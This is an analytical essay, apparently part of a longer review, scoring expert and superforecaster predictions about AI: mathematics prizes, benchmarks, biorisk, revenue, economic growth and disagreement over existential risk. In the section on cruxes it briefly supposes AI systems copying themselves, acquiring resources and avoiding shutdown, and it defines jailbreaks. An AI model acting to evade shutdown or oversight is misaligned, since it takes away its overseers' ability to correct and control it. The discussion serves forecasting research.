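In September 2026, about a year after the panel's forecasts, AI seems to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow. Todd notes that nobody has formally validated the solution yet and that doing so could take several years.

A 10% forecast isn't necessarily bad even if the solution holds up, but the panel's numbers look suspiciously like a forecast in which AI makes no difference. One solution in 25 years is a rate of 4% a year. If that rate had continued, the chance of another solution would have been about 9% by the end of 2027 and 19% by the end of 2030, almost exactly the experts' medians. The experts went noticeably higher only for 2040, where the same calculation gives about 46%. They may have reached their numbers in other ways, but many of the panelists with low forecasts did cite the slow history of these problems. If the solution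 is correct, this is a good example of an outside view failing because AI had begun to do work that only people had done before.

Others had an inside view that now looks better. In January 2025 Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, had said that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems, later identified as Navier–Stokes, perhaps within a year and a half. Panelists with high forecasts often treated this as strong evidence. Those with low forecasts seldom mentioned it, or dismissed it as corporate talk. One quoted the Clay institute's president, who had said in June 2025 that AI was very far from being able to say anything serious about the problems. Hassabis seems to have been right about the problem and only a few months early, though OpenAI announced the solution.

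Some low forecasts may have reflected the prize's rules more than doubts about AI. At least two years must pass between publishing a solution and winning the prize, and many panelists thought this made the 2027 and 2030 dates almost impossible to meet. Those panelists could have expected AI to produce a solution by 2027 and still given a very low forecast.

AI researchers outside the panel were much less accurate. In December 2024, AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 people who had published at leading AI conferences. Their median date for AI solving a problem of this kind was about 2054, according to Todd. The previous edition's estimate was 27 years away, or around 2050, according to VentureBeat's *Survey says there’s a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*, so the date had not moved closer despite a year or so of rapid progress in AI.

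LEAP's experts gave a 60% chance by 2040, which made them at least 14 years more optimistic than these researchers. The two questions differ, because LEAP's also counted substantial help from AI. LEAP's experts had also seen AI reach gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad a month or two before they answered. Even so, knowing how to build AI systems evidently didn't help most researchers predict what the systems would do in mathematics. Todd found very few people who had publicly predicted what happened. One was Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. The AI critic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

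### Todd's scorecard

In an October 2026 review, Todd ranks the groups by how well they anticipated the previous 18 months of AI progress, with superforecasters and the public last. AI experts did better but expected too little progress, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. His rule of thumb is that whatever the leaders said would happen in six months took between six and 18 months.

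LEAP's published medians support what Todd says about the public. They give much weaker support for ranking superforecasters below experts, because the two groups gave such similar answers on mathematics and time horizons. Todd also cites superforecasters' forecasts of AI companies' revenue, which were too low, and superforecasters were somewhat more cautious than experts overall in both the XPT and LEAP's first three waves. Ranking them below experts for this period is reasonable, but the gap is small, and for 2026 it may have disappeared.

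His verdict on company leaders is harder to accept. Murphy and colleagues say those leaders predicted human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029, and most of that period is still to come. Musk's prediction that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025 was substantially wrong. A rule that allows events to take up to three times as long as promised is also generous. If it applied to longer forecasts too, AI promised in two years could arrive in six and still count in the leaders' favour.

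Todd isn't a neutral judge. He chose which questions to discuss, and in March 2025 he published an article arguing that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, which critics said bought into company hype. A review finding that almost everybody underestimated AI partly vindicates him. But he is frank about his own mistakes, counting about three of the article's rough predictions as on track and three or four as too slow. Of the LEAP forecasts he scores, three were within the ranges he gave and two were much too low.

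One of Todd's two misses may be smaller than he suggests. He says he predicted a FrontierMath score of 32% for the end of 2026 and calls this more bullish than most. But LEAP asked about 2025, 2027 and 2030, not 2026, and the median expert had already predicted 31% for 2025. If Todd's 32% was his forecast for the end of 2025, it was about nine points too low, and he was wrong to compare it with the 94% score in September 2026.

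#### Why he was too slow

Todd gives two explanations for his errors. First, AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 it wasn't clear whether the faster trend would last, so he often put his forecasts about halfway between that trend and the older, slower one. This is sensible for someone who thinks the two trends equally likely, but it guarantees missing whichever one occurs. Progress stayed on the faster trend. Second, he says he gave too little weight to the chance that progress would speed up further.

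Todd's second explanation is that he misread growth on a logarithmic curve, where a rise from 2% to 4% is the same size as one from 10% to 20% because both are doublings. Someone who expected the score to rise by two points each time would predict an increase from 10% to only 12%. This helps explain his miss on LiveCodeBench Pro, where he forecast 23% for the end of 2026. Going from one problem in 15 to eight in 15 is a rise of 47 percentage points, but it takes only three doublings.

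The curve explains much less of the surprise on FrontierMath. The best score rose from 19% in April 2025 to 40.7% at the end of the year. Adding the same number of points over the next eight and a half months would have given about 62% in September 2026. Near the top of a scale, it is better to project the ratio of problems solved to problems unsolved, which had nearly tripled. If it had nearly tripled again, the score would have been about 67%. The actual score was 94%, so most of the surprise in 2026 came from faster progress, which even a forecaster who read the curve correctly would have missed.

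Todd thinks he had corrected both errors by the end of 2025. He forecast a six-hour 80% time horizon for the end of 2026, well above the medians of all three LEAP groups, and in October he judged the forecast to be on track.

### The question about three scenarios

FRI described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress, and asked experts what percentage of LEAP's panelists would choose each as the best match at the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI can outcompete any human software engineer and independently develop cures for cancer. The experts' average answer for that scenario was 23%. This became one of LEAP's most quoted early findings, reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030, although FRI hadn't asked for a probability.

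A forecast of how people will vote isn't a forecast of what they are voting on. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, titotal, who also criticised the AI 2027 model, works through the difference. To adapt one of those examples, suppose an expert thinks there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. If it happens, the expert expects 90% of the panel to recognise it; if it doesn't, 20% will choose "rapid" anyway. The average share is then

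0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% ≈ 36%

The best answer is 36% because FRI scores forecasts by their squared error. With absolute error, it would be 20%, the more likely of the two results. An expert could therefore correctly answer 36% or 20% from the same belief, depending on the scoring rule, and neither answer gives the 23% that readers want to know.

Panelists probably didn't make this calculation. The question was three and a half pages long, mostly descriptions of the scenarios, and at least one superforecaster on the panel, David Mathers, has said that he misread it. Some presumably gave their own probability of rapid progress while others predicted the vote, so it's unclear what the average of 23% measures.

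FRI corrected its report, which now states that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. Karger defended the design to titotal, saying that FRI can score a forecast of a vote, whereas people may still disagree in 2030 about how rapid progress has been. He also said that the mistake doesn't affect the report's five main findings, which all have other supporting evidence. titotal accepts the rest of the report but wishes FRI had also asked for people's own probabilities.

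Yarrow Bouchard, who first noticed the problem, also objects that the slow scenario isn't slow. In it, household robots make coffee and load dishwashers in some homes by the end of 2030, while Metaculus users didn't expect a reliable general household robot until mid-2032. Presenting this as the slowest option could make panelists think that faster progress is normal. FRI asked only which scenario would be the closest match, so someone expecting almost no progress could still choose "slow", but the slow scenario could still affect how panelists judge the other two.

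### Superforecasters catch up

In April and May 2026, FRI repeated a question it had asked in the first wave about nine months earlier. Panelists rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards. Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture.

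| Average expected level | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The superforecasters moved about twice as far as the experts and closed half of the gap between them. Their most common choice for the likeliest outcome went from "technology of the decade" in 2025 to "technology of the century" in 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute compared the same people at both times, so, unlike in the XPT, changes in who took part can't have produced the shift. But the shift was an average. About 15% of participants raised their estimate by more than one level, and 11% lowered it by more than one.

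Superforecasters now expect specific abilities sooner than experts do. FRI defined AGI as AI that outperforms a professional in the top tenth on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80% chance that most LEAP panelists would agree before 2100 that such AI exists. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

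This question asks for the probability of a majority verdict, so it avoids confusing vote shares with probabilities, but the answers still depend on whether panelists would recognise AGI. The dates also assume that AGI arrives this century, which is easy to overlook. An expert who gives an 80% chance of AGI this century, with a median date of 2050 if it arrives, gives only a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. Judging by the median expert's 75% point of 2065, that expert's overall chance of AGI wouldn't reach 50% until the late 2050s. That is about three decades later than the dates Kokotajlo and Lifland gave in 2026.

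In the XPT, superforecasters expected AI with a long list of advanced abilities to arrive 14 years later than experts did. Superforecasters now expect capable AI sooner than experts do, though the XPT used different definitions and participants, so the size of the change isn't meaningful. Any remaining disagreement between the two groups over AI's dangers can hardly be because superforecasters think capable AI is further away.

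The superforecasters may have reconsidered because of their earlier errors. FRI has published their poor results on the XPT's AI benchmarks, and Mythos arrived while some may still have been answering the spring survey. They may also have copied the experts to some extent, since FRI publishes each group's forecasts after every wave, but copying alone wouldn't explain why their dates are now earlier than the experts'.

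In a survey wave published in February 2026, the superforecasters' median forecast was that AI would beat the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench by 2028, earlier than the other groups expected, Good Judgment reports. By July, the Forecasting Research Institute had concluded in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several AI systems had probably matched that score.

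Good Judgment objects that most questions settled so far are short-range and have plenty of data, which gives AI an advantage. But a separate Metaculus contest also points to near-equality. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by only 0.26 points per question, a lead that could easily be luck. Their lead had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025.

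Answers to another question in the spring 2026 survey suggest that the superforecasters think about AI trends more consistently than the other groups. FRI asked when AI would be able to complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. All three groups had expected this time horizon to grow from 1.5 hours to between 3 and 3.5 hours during the rest of 2026, doubling about every seven or eight months. At that pace, AI would reach eight hours by about the end of 2027, which is close to the superforecasters' date. The experts' date implies that progress will slow considerably right after 2026, and the public's implies that it will nearly stop.

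## Forecasts of AI's effects: biological risk, revenue, work and growth

By 2026, both superforecasters and experts had a record of underestimating AI's performance on benchmarks. But most people care about benchmark scores only as a clue to how AI will affect them, such as whether it will help someone start an epidemic or leave them without a job. Forecasters have made many predictions about these effects, but only a few can be checked so far.

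### Biological risk

In July 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) published *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, a study of whether large language models (LLMs) could help someone cause an epidemic. FRI asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters how likely people were to cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000. The median expert said 0.3%.

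Participants then estimated the risk again, assuming that AI had reached one of 13 levels of ability by early 2026. One level was matching the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers troubleshooting laboratory experiments. If AI could do that, the median expert thought the risk would be 1.5%, five times the original estimate. The superforecasters gave similar answers.

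Most participants didn't expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030, but it did within months of the survey. By April 2025, FRI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio had found that OpenAI's o3 model matched the top team. AI had probably also reached another of the 13 levels, which involved answering long questions about creating biological threats.

The capability forecast was therefore wrong by at least five years, but nobody can score the forecast of harm yet. Even after 2028, if there has been no such epidemic, the result will favour 0.3% over 1.5% by odds of only about 1.01 to 1.

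The experts' 0.3% estimate seems to have depended on AI being slow to reach these levels. If the risk is 1.5% when AI can match the virologists, an overall risk of 0.3% allows at most a 20% chance of AI matching them by early 2026, and the chance is that high only if there is no risk otherwise. Medians from a group don't have to fit together exactly, but by the experts' own reasoning the 0.3% was out of date by the time FRI published it.

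The experts in the study also estimated how much precautions would reduce the risk. The median expert put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus. That estimate fell to 0.4% if, in addition, AI companies kept their models closed and protected them against jailbreaks (tricks for getting around a model's safeguards), and the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders. By these estimates, the precautions would remove about nine-tenths of the added risk. Forecasting this kind of harm therefore requires predicting what companies and governments will do as well as what AI will be able to do.

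#### A trial with novices

A model that does well on a written virology test may still be unable to guide an untrained person through real laboratory work. The nonprofit Active Site tested this in a randomised trial in the summer of 2025. Over eight weeks, 153 novices attempted tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus. Half the novices could use only the internet, and the rest could also use LLMs, including some with their biosecurity safeguards removed.

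FRI asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict how many novices would complete all three. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) compares their median forecasts with the results.

| | Internet only | Internet and LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All respondents | 12% | 27% |
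| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The superforecasters were the most accurate, followed by the biosecurity experts and then the virologists. But the superforecasters did better mainly because they expected novices to struggle in a laboratory. Their median forecasts implied that LLMs would raise the success rate by about eight percentage points, and the virologists' implied about ten. Neither group foresaw that LLMs would make no clear difference. The groups were small, and the differences between them weren't statistically significant.

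The trial was also small. The percentages amount to roughly five successful novices without LLMs and four with them, so the trial can't rule out a moderate benefit, and newer models may help more. Still, people had overestimated how useful AI would be in the laboratory soon after others had underestimated how well it would do on the virology test, so raising every AI forecast in response to benchmark results would have made this one less accurate.

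The same 77 people also gave a median estimate of 0.3% for the risk of an outbreak in 2028, caused deliberately or by accident, that would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage. FRI ran this survey after o3 had matched the virologists, and it defined an outbreak more broadly than the earlier study did, so an answer consistent with that study would have been at least 1.5%. The two studies surveyed different people, and some in the later one may not have heard about o3. But people may also give too much weight to a single development when a question asks them to imagine it, and much less when it happens.

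After learning the trial's results, respondents lowered their median forecast only slightly, to 0.2%. Parry and colleagues asked them to imagine a future trial in which 25% of novices succeeded with LLMs and 5% without. Respondents put the risk in that case at 0.7%.

### Revenue and use at work

Revenue shows how much customers are willing to pay for AI. LEAP's superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion at the end of 2026. By Todd's count, the two companies had already reached $100 billion in July.

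The superforecasters' forecast therefore looks too low, but they hadn't expected slow growth. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had about $30 billion in revenue at the end of 2025, so $90 billion for just two of them meant roughly tripling in a year. Earlier software companies had seldom grown that fast. *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* cites data from the investor ICONIQ showing that software companies' growth rate tends to fall by a third to a half each time revenue doubles beyond $50 million.

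OpenAI's revenue grew by 200–300% in 2025 to about $20 billion, so that rule of thumb predicts between $33 billion and $47 billion at the end of 2026. Anthropic's revenue grew by about 800% in 2025 but can't have been much more than $10 billion by the end of that year, so the rule predicts at most about $33 billion. Todd puts Anthropic's revenue in September at about $65 billion, roughly twice that. The two predictions add up to at most $80 billion, so the superforecasters expected more revenue than the history of software companies implied, but their forecast was still too low.

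Todd, by contrast, now thinks his median forecast of $225 billion for the leading AI companies' revenue at the end of 2026 could be too high.

People have also used AI at work more than LEAP's experts expected. The experts' median forecast was that generative AI would assist with 4% of American work hours in 2025, but Todd puts the actual figure at 5.7%. For 2030, Murphy and colleagues report a median forecast of 18%, which would require growth of about 26% a year from 5.7%.

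These figures show how widely people use AI, but not how much it helps. An employee who spends an hour with a chatbot might finish twice as much work or no more than usual. Economic growth depends on how much more work people get done with AI, which is harder to predict than revenue or use.

### Growth and employment

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports forecasts of the American economy in 2030 and 2050 from 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. A group led by FRI researchers and Ezra Karger ran the survey between October 2025 and February 2026. It took about eight hours to complete, and only about 3% of invited experts finished it.

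Participants gave overall forecasts and then separate forecasts for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks and matches them on cost and reliability. On average, economists gave this scenario a 14% chance, AI experts 16% and superforecasters 13%.

| Median forecast | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
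| Yearly GDP growth, 2025–29 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| The same, with rapid AI progress | 3.3% | 3.7% | 3.7% |
| Yearly GDP growth, 2045–49 | 2.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% |
| The same, with rapid AI progress | 3.5% | 5.3% | 4.0% |
| Adults working or seeking work, 2050 | 58.3% | 60% | 58.2% |
| The same, with rapid AI progress | 55% | 54% | 54.6% |

The superforecasters were no more cautious about growth than the economists. All three groups expected the economy to grow in the late 2020s at about its recent rate of 2.4% a year. Even if AI surpassed people at most tasks, the median economist expected it to add only about one percentage point to annual growth. That would make the economy 25% larger in 2050 than the economists' overall forecast implies. Some economists and technologists have discussed much faster growth, of around 30% a year.

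In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, economists often pointed out that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity measurably. They also mentioned shortages of energy and chips, an ageing population and trade wars. Karger and his coauthors suspect that some participants stayed too close to past growth rates because the survey displayed those rates prominently.

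#### Results so far

These growth forecasts are averages over five years, so it is too early to score them. Todd notes that AI has not yet had large effects on GDP or employment, which is what most forecasters expected.

The economists' median forecast for annual labour productivity growth to 2030 was 2.0%, or 3.2% with rapid AI progress. The rate in 2025 was 1.9%, so even if the 2.0% forecast turns out to be right, assuming no change would have been about as accurate.

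AI may already be affecting some workers. The economists' paper cites a study in which employment among 22- to 25-year-olds fell by 13% in the occupations most exposed to AI, relative to other workers. Researchers in Denmark found a similar decline, but it wasn't strongly linked to whether firms had adopted AI, so something else may have caused it.

Other forecasts will take much longer to check. The Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP what share of new employees at the 15 largest technology companies would have a year's experience or less. That share was about 7% in late 2025, down from 15% in 2023. For 2040, the median expert expected 7.8% and the median superforecaster 10%.

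#### What economists disagree about

Two economists might predict different growth because they expect different amounts of AI progress, or because they disagree about how the same progress would affect the economy. The economist Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that most of the disagreement was about AI progress. Karger and colleagues tested this by estimating how much of the variation in the economists' growth forecasts for 2030 came from each source.

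About 84% of the variation came from each economist's own uncertainty. Another 16.1% came from economists expecting different growth in the same AI scenario, and only 0.3% from their disagreeing about how likely rapid progress was. On these figures, economists disagreed almost entirely about the effects of AI.

The method probably exaggerates the disagreement about AI's effects somewhat. Because it combines the slow and moderate scenarios, it treats disagreement about which of the two is more likely as disagreement about AI's effects. The error can't be large, because the median growth forecasts for the two scenarios were only 0.6 percentage points apart. Participants may also have pictured different kinds of AI when reading the same description. Karger and his coauthors acknowledge this possibility but found little sign of it in the written explanations.

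The result also reflects how little most economists expect AI to affect growth. If even rapid progress adds only about a percentage point, disagreements about how likely it is can't change growth forecasts much. Timing would affect the forecasts far more among people who think very capable AI would transform the economy.

LEAP's experts expect somewhat larger effects. In a survey from June and July 2026, they forecast 5% growth in advanced economies in 2050 if AI progress is rapid, with a one in ten chance of growth of at least 10%. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, they expected Americans to live ten years longer by 2100 with rapid progress than with slow, but not to be much more satisfied with their lives.

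### If AI speeds up AI research

Soon after GPT-5's release, METR and FRI asked eight AI experts and ten superforecasters how likely AI progress was to become three times faster before 2029, and what would happen to society if it did. The survey thus separated forecasts of AI capability from forecasts of its effects. All eight experts had some experience forecasting AI trends, so they were AI forecasters as much as domain experts.

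The survey measured progress by "effective compute", the extra computing power that older methods would need to match a newer model. This measure counts both greater computing power and better methods. Progress would count as three times faster if effective compute grew as much in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to the start of 2024.

At first, the median expert gave a 20% chance that progress would accelerate, and the median superforecaster gave 8%. Participants were then asked to assume that AI could beat human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month. Under that shared assumption the two groups nearly agreed, as the experts' median barely moved, to 20.5%, while the superforecasters' rose to 18%.

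The experts and superforecasters disagreed much more about what would happen to society. The survey asked about four extreme events, including a disaster on the scale of COVID-19 and global energy use doubling or halving within a year. The experts' median estimates were above 18% for all four, and the superforecasters' were below 0.5%. Both groups raised their estimates when they assumed AI progress had become three or ten times faster, but the gap between them remained.

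Part of the gap may come from how the two groups interpreted the question. The experts generally assumed that progress three times faster meant AGI had arrived, but only some of the superforecasters did. Superforecasters also thought that physical limits and human intervention would prevent such extreme changes. Another sample could give quite different medians, because there were so few participants and their answers differed by several orders of magnitude. But the XPT's superforecasters and experts had also remained far apart on extinction when they assumed that AGI would arrive.

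### Does accuracy on capabilities carry over?

People who foresee AI's capabilities will probably also foresee its effects. Customers pay for AI because of what it can do, so someone who expected models to remain bad at programming would have had little reason to predict Anthropic's growth. Forecasters in general have underestimated benchmark scores, revenue and the use of AI at work, which suggests that all three errors came partly from expecting too little of the technology.

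But even a group that is right about capabilities can be wrong about their effects. The AI Futures Project notes that AI Digest's respondents predicted benchmarks well in 2025, but not revenue or public concern. The link between a capability and an effect seems to weaken as the number of steps between them grows. Revenue and use at work have both exceeded forecasts, but economic growth and employment have changed about as little as most people expected, and LLMs helped laboratory novices less than forecasters thought they would.

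Those extra steps often depend on whether businesses reorganise, how governments regulate AI and how the public reacts. Superforecasters may be better at judging these than AI experts, because their track record comes from political and economic questions. The laboratory trial gives this some support, and so do the XPT's climate questions, where superforecasters were less inclined than experts to overestimate a new technology. But their revenue forecast was too low, which is evidence against the idea because it was an economic question due within a year or so.

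Only a few forecasts of AI's effects can be checked so far, and most of those concern the first year or two of widespread AI use. Nearly everyone predicted that overall growth and employment would change little by now, so the results don't show which forecasters are better. They also don't show who is right about much more capable AI.

#### Two forecasts in one

A forecast of harm from advanced AI usually combines two judgments. If a harm can happen only after AI gains a certain capability, then

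P(harm) = P(capability) × P(harm given capability)

Suppose Anna and Ben make the following forecasts.

| | Chance of the capability | Chance of harm given the capability | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 20% | 2% | 0.4% |
| Ben | 60% | 10% | 6% |

If AI then gains the capability, Ben was the better forecaster on that question, by odds of 3 to 1. Anna should raise her estimate of the probability of harm to 2%, and Ben should raise his to 10%. Ben's success doesn't directly show which estimate is closer to the truth, because that part of their forecasts hasn't been tested yet.

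Now suppose Claire trusted them equally at the start. The average of their estimates was 3.2%. If she thinks that judging AI's capabilities and judging its dangers are unrelated skills, she should still trust them equally on the second question, and her estimate becomes the average of 2% and 10%, which is 6%. If she thinks someone who is right about the first is just as likely to be right about the second, she should give Ben three times as much weight as Anna:

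0.75 × 10% + 0.25 × 2% = 8%

So Claire's estimate should nearly double because the capability has arrived, whether or not accuracy carries over. How far she trusts Ben on the second question makes only the difference between 6% and 8%. The two surveys on biological risk suggest that people don't always revise their estimates even when a capability arrives.

Researchers can test part of the second judgment without waiting for a disaster, by scoring forecasts of the steps that would lead to one. If Active Site repeated its trial with newer models, respondents to the laboratory survey predict (at the median) that 7% of novices with access to LLMs would complete the core tasks in 2026, and 11% in 2030.

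## Why forecasters disagree: two studies of the arguments

The XPT showed that superforecasters and AI experts disagreed about extinction, but not which beliefs caused the disagreement. In the spring of 2023, two organizations tried to find out. FRI brought together people with opposite views and had them look for questions whose answers would change their minds. Good Judgment asked superforecasters to estimate the probability of each step in a well-known argument that AI will seek power and escape human control.

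### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried experts

FRI's project was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out what evidence would settle their dispute. It ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023, just after GPT-4's release. Rosenberg and colleagues recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had given AI extinction less than a 1% chance in the XPT and had explained their forecasts well. The 11 "concerned" participants were all AI safety researchers or generalists who knew a lot about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, had recommended some of them. Several of the concerned participants also had strong public records of short-range forecasting, so the dispute wasn't simply between forecasters and experts.

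Participants forecast whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant either human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

The median sceptic worked on the project for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side. The pair summarised each other's views and then looked for cruxes. Most of the sceptics also attended question sessions with specialists in AI risk.

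The participants' views barely changed. The sceptics' median estimate went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's went from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six said this was because governments and the public were starting to take AI risk seriously, which had nothing to do with the sceptics' arguments. The sceptics' average fell from 0.54% to 0.46% even though their median rose, so it isn't clear that they became more worried.

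Small changes in belief are common in projects like this. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had taken part in such collaborations whether anyone had changed their mind. About 34% reported a change, 24% reported none, and 41% said it was complicated.

FRI picked these people because they disagreed, which limits what the study can show. Their gap of about 20 percentage points is much larger than the gap between typical experts and superforecasters, since the XPT's AI experts had put the chance of extinction at only 3%. People with less extreme views might also have persuaded each other more easily.

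Some of the sceptics objected to being treated as an extreme. One wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another argued that governments should respond to a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying just as they would to a 25% chance. The two sides may have been closer on policy than on probabilities, though that doesn't solve the problem of how FRI chose them. "Sceptic" is also a misleading name for people who thought the danger deserved serious attention.

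### How to measure a crux

A question about 2030 is a good crux if its answer is uncertain and would change someone's estimate of the risk. The study gives the example of Alice, who thinks AI has a 20% chance of causing an existential catastrophe. She also thinks there is a 35% chance that, by 2030, AI will copy itself and avoid being shut down. If that happens, she will raise her estimate of catastrophe to 28%. If it doesn't, she will lower it to 15.7%. Her expected change is

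0.35 × 8 + 0.65 × 4.3 ≈ 5.6 percentage points

Her two possible future estimates, weighted by how likely each is, still average 20%, as they must if she is consistent.

A more alarming event can be a worse crux. Suppose Alice gives some disaster a 1% chance of happening by 2030, and seeing it happen would raise her estimate to 60%. Her expected change is only 0.8 points, because she will almost certainly learn that the disaster didn't happen.

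If a question's value were measured by how many percentage points it moved a forecast, nearly every question would look useless to someone who starts at 0.1%. Rosenberg and colleagues therefore measured how much the answer would be expected to improve a person's logarithmic score, as a share of the improvement from knowing for certain whether AI will cause a catastrophe. Alice's question is worth about 2% of that maximum, similar to the best questions for the concerned group.

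FRI also measured whether the answer to a question would bring two people's forecasts closer together. The best question was whether METR, or a similar group, would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI systems could plan how to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The table shows the forecasts of a typical pair, called Blake and Yael in the study.

| | Current estimate of catastrophe | Chance that METR finds these abilities | Estimate if it does | Estimate if it doesn't |
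|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blake (sceptic) | 0.2% | 15% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Yael (concerned) | 22.9% | 31.5% | 30.5% | 19.4% |

Blake and Yael are now 22.7 points apart. If METR finds these abilities, they will be 30.3 points apart, and if it doesn't, 19.2. FRI combined their two forecasts of METR's finding into a probability of about 22%, so the expected gap is

0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2 ≈ 21.6 points

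Resolving the best crux would therefore close about one percentage point of the gap, or about 5% of their disagreement on the study's logarithmic measure. The two would move closer only if METR found nothing, because that would reassure Yael. If METR found the abilities, they would be further apart than before.

### The strongest and weakest cruxes

The METR question was the best at narrowing the gap for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant. The table compares it with some of the other questions. The last two columns give each group's median estimate of the probability of existential catastrophe if the event happens. Before participants considered any of these events, the medians were 0.1% for sceptics and 25% for concerned participants.

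| Event by 2030 | Chance: sceptics | Chance: concerned | Risk if it happens: sceptics | Risk if it happens: concerned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR finds the dangerous abilities | 1% | 25% | 1% | 25% |
| Superforecasters' median for AI extinction reaches 5% | 5% | 30% | 1% | 28% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates | 3% | 20% | 0.1% | 6% |
| Major powers are at war for at least a year | 2% | 11.5% | 0.2% | 40% |
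| AI solves one of a list of famous mathematical problems | 20% | 10% | 0.12% | 20% |
| The US economy grows by an average of 4% a year | 10% | 25% | 0.1% | 25% |

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. If three of the five halved their estimates, the median concerned participant's estimate would fall from 25% to 6%, while the median sceptic's wouldn't change. For each group, the most informative question about 2030 was whether people who already shared their views would change their minds.

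If a careful person you trust becomes much less worried, they have probably learned something that would also reassure you, so following them isn't necessarily conformity. But the finding shows that neither group thought much of the other's judgment. One sceptic said the alignment researchers hadn't been convincing so far, so a change in their views wouldn't necessarily be a reason to follow them.

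Several popular subjects were poor cruxes. The median person in each group wouldn't change their estimate at all if the American economy grew faster, if the government required companies to test AI before releasing it, or if AI became a partisan issue.

The mathematics question has probably been answered. The question was whether AI would be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture, one of Hilbert's unsolved problems or a Millennium Prize problem. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which is on both Hilbert's list and the Millennium list. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that independent mathematicians confirmed the proof with several proof-checking programs.

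The sceptics had thought this twice as likely as the concerned group had, so the result is slight evidence that the sceptics are better at forecasting AI's abilities. But by the participants' own forecasts, it would hardly change anyone's view of the danger or narrow the disagreement between the groups. The median concerned participant expected to put the risk at 20% if AI solved such a problem and at about 24% if it didn't.

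But people may not react as they predict. Participants spent only about ten minutes on most of these questions. Concerned participants also said that new AI policies would barely affect their estimates, but some later lowered them during the study because of growing political attention to AI.

The low value of these cruxes is some evidence that the groups' main disagreement isn't about the next few years. But FRI tested the questions one at a time, and several surprises together might change people's minds much more. There is also a mathematical limit on how much a sceptic can expect to change their mind. Someone who gives catastrophe a 0.1% chance can't consistently believe there is more than a 10% chance that new evidence will raise their estimate to 1%, because their current estimate would then have to be higher than 0.1%.

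### Whether they understood each other

After the XPT, Scott Alexander and others suggested that the superforecasters hadn't had time to absorb the arguments for AI risk. FRI tested this by asking participants at the end of the project to list the three best arguments on each side.

The lists mostly matched. Both groups knew that sceptics thought killing everyone would be hard, that many things would have to go wrong, and that the case for AI risk was mostly theoretical. Both also knew that the concerned group thought alignment was a hard technical problem and that competition would make companies careless. They also agreed on the importance of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all benefit from gaining resources and avoiding shutdown.

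A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the concerned group's own list began with the claim that humanity's survival requires many things to go right. The sceptics' version of that group's case left this claim out. They could repeat the individual arguments but may have missed the assumption that connected them.

Rosenberg and colleagues call their evidence that misunderstanding doesn't explain the disagreement "moderate" in the summary and "strong" in the conclusion. "Moderate" seems more accurate. The project makes it hard to believe that a few more hours of reading would have closed the gap, but people can summarise an argument without seeing why someone finds it convincing.

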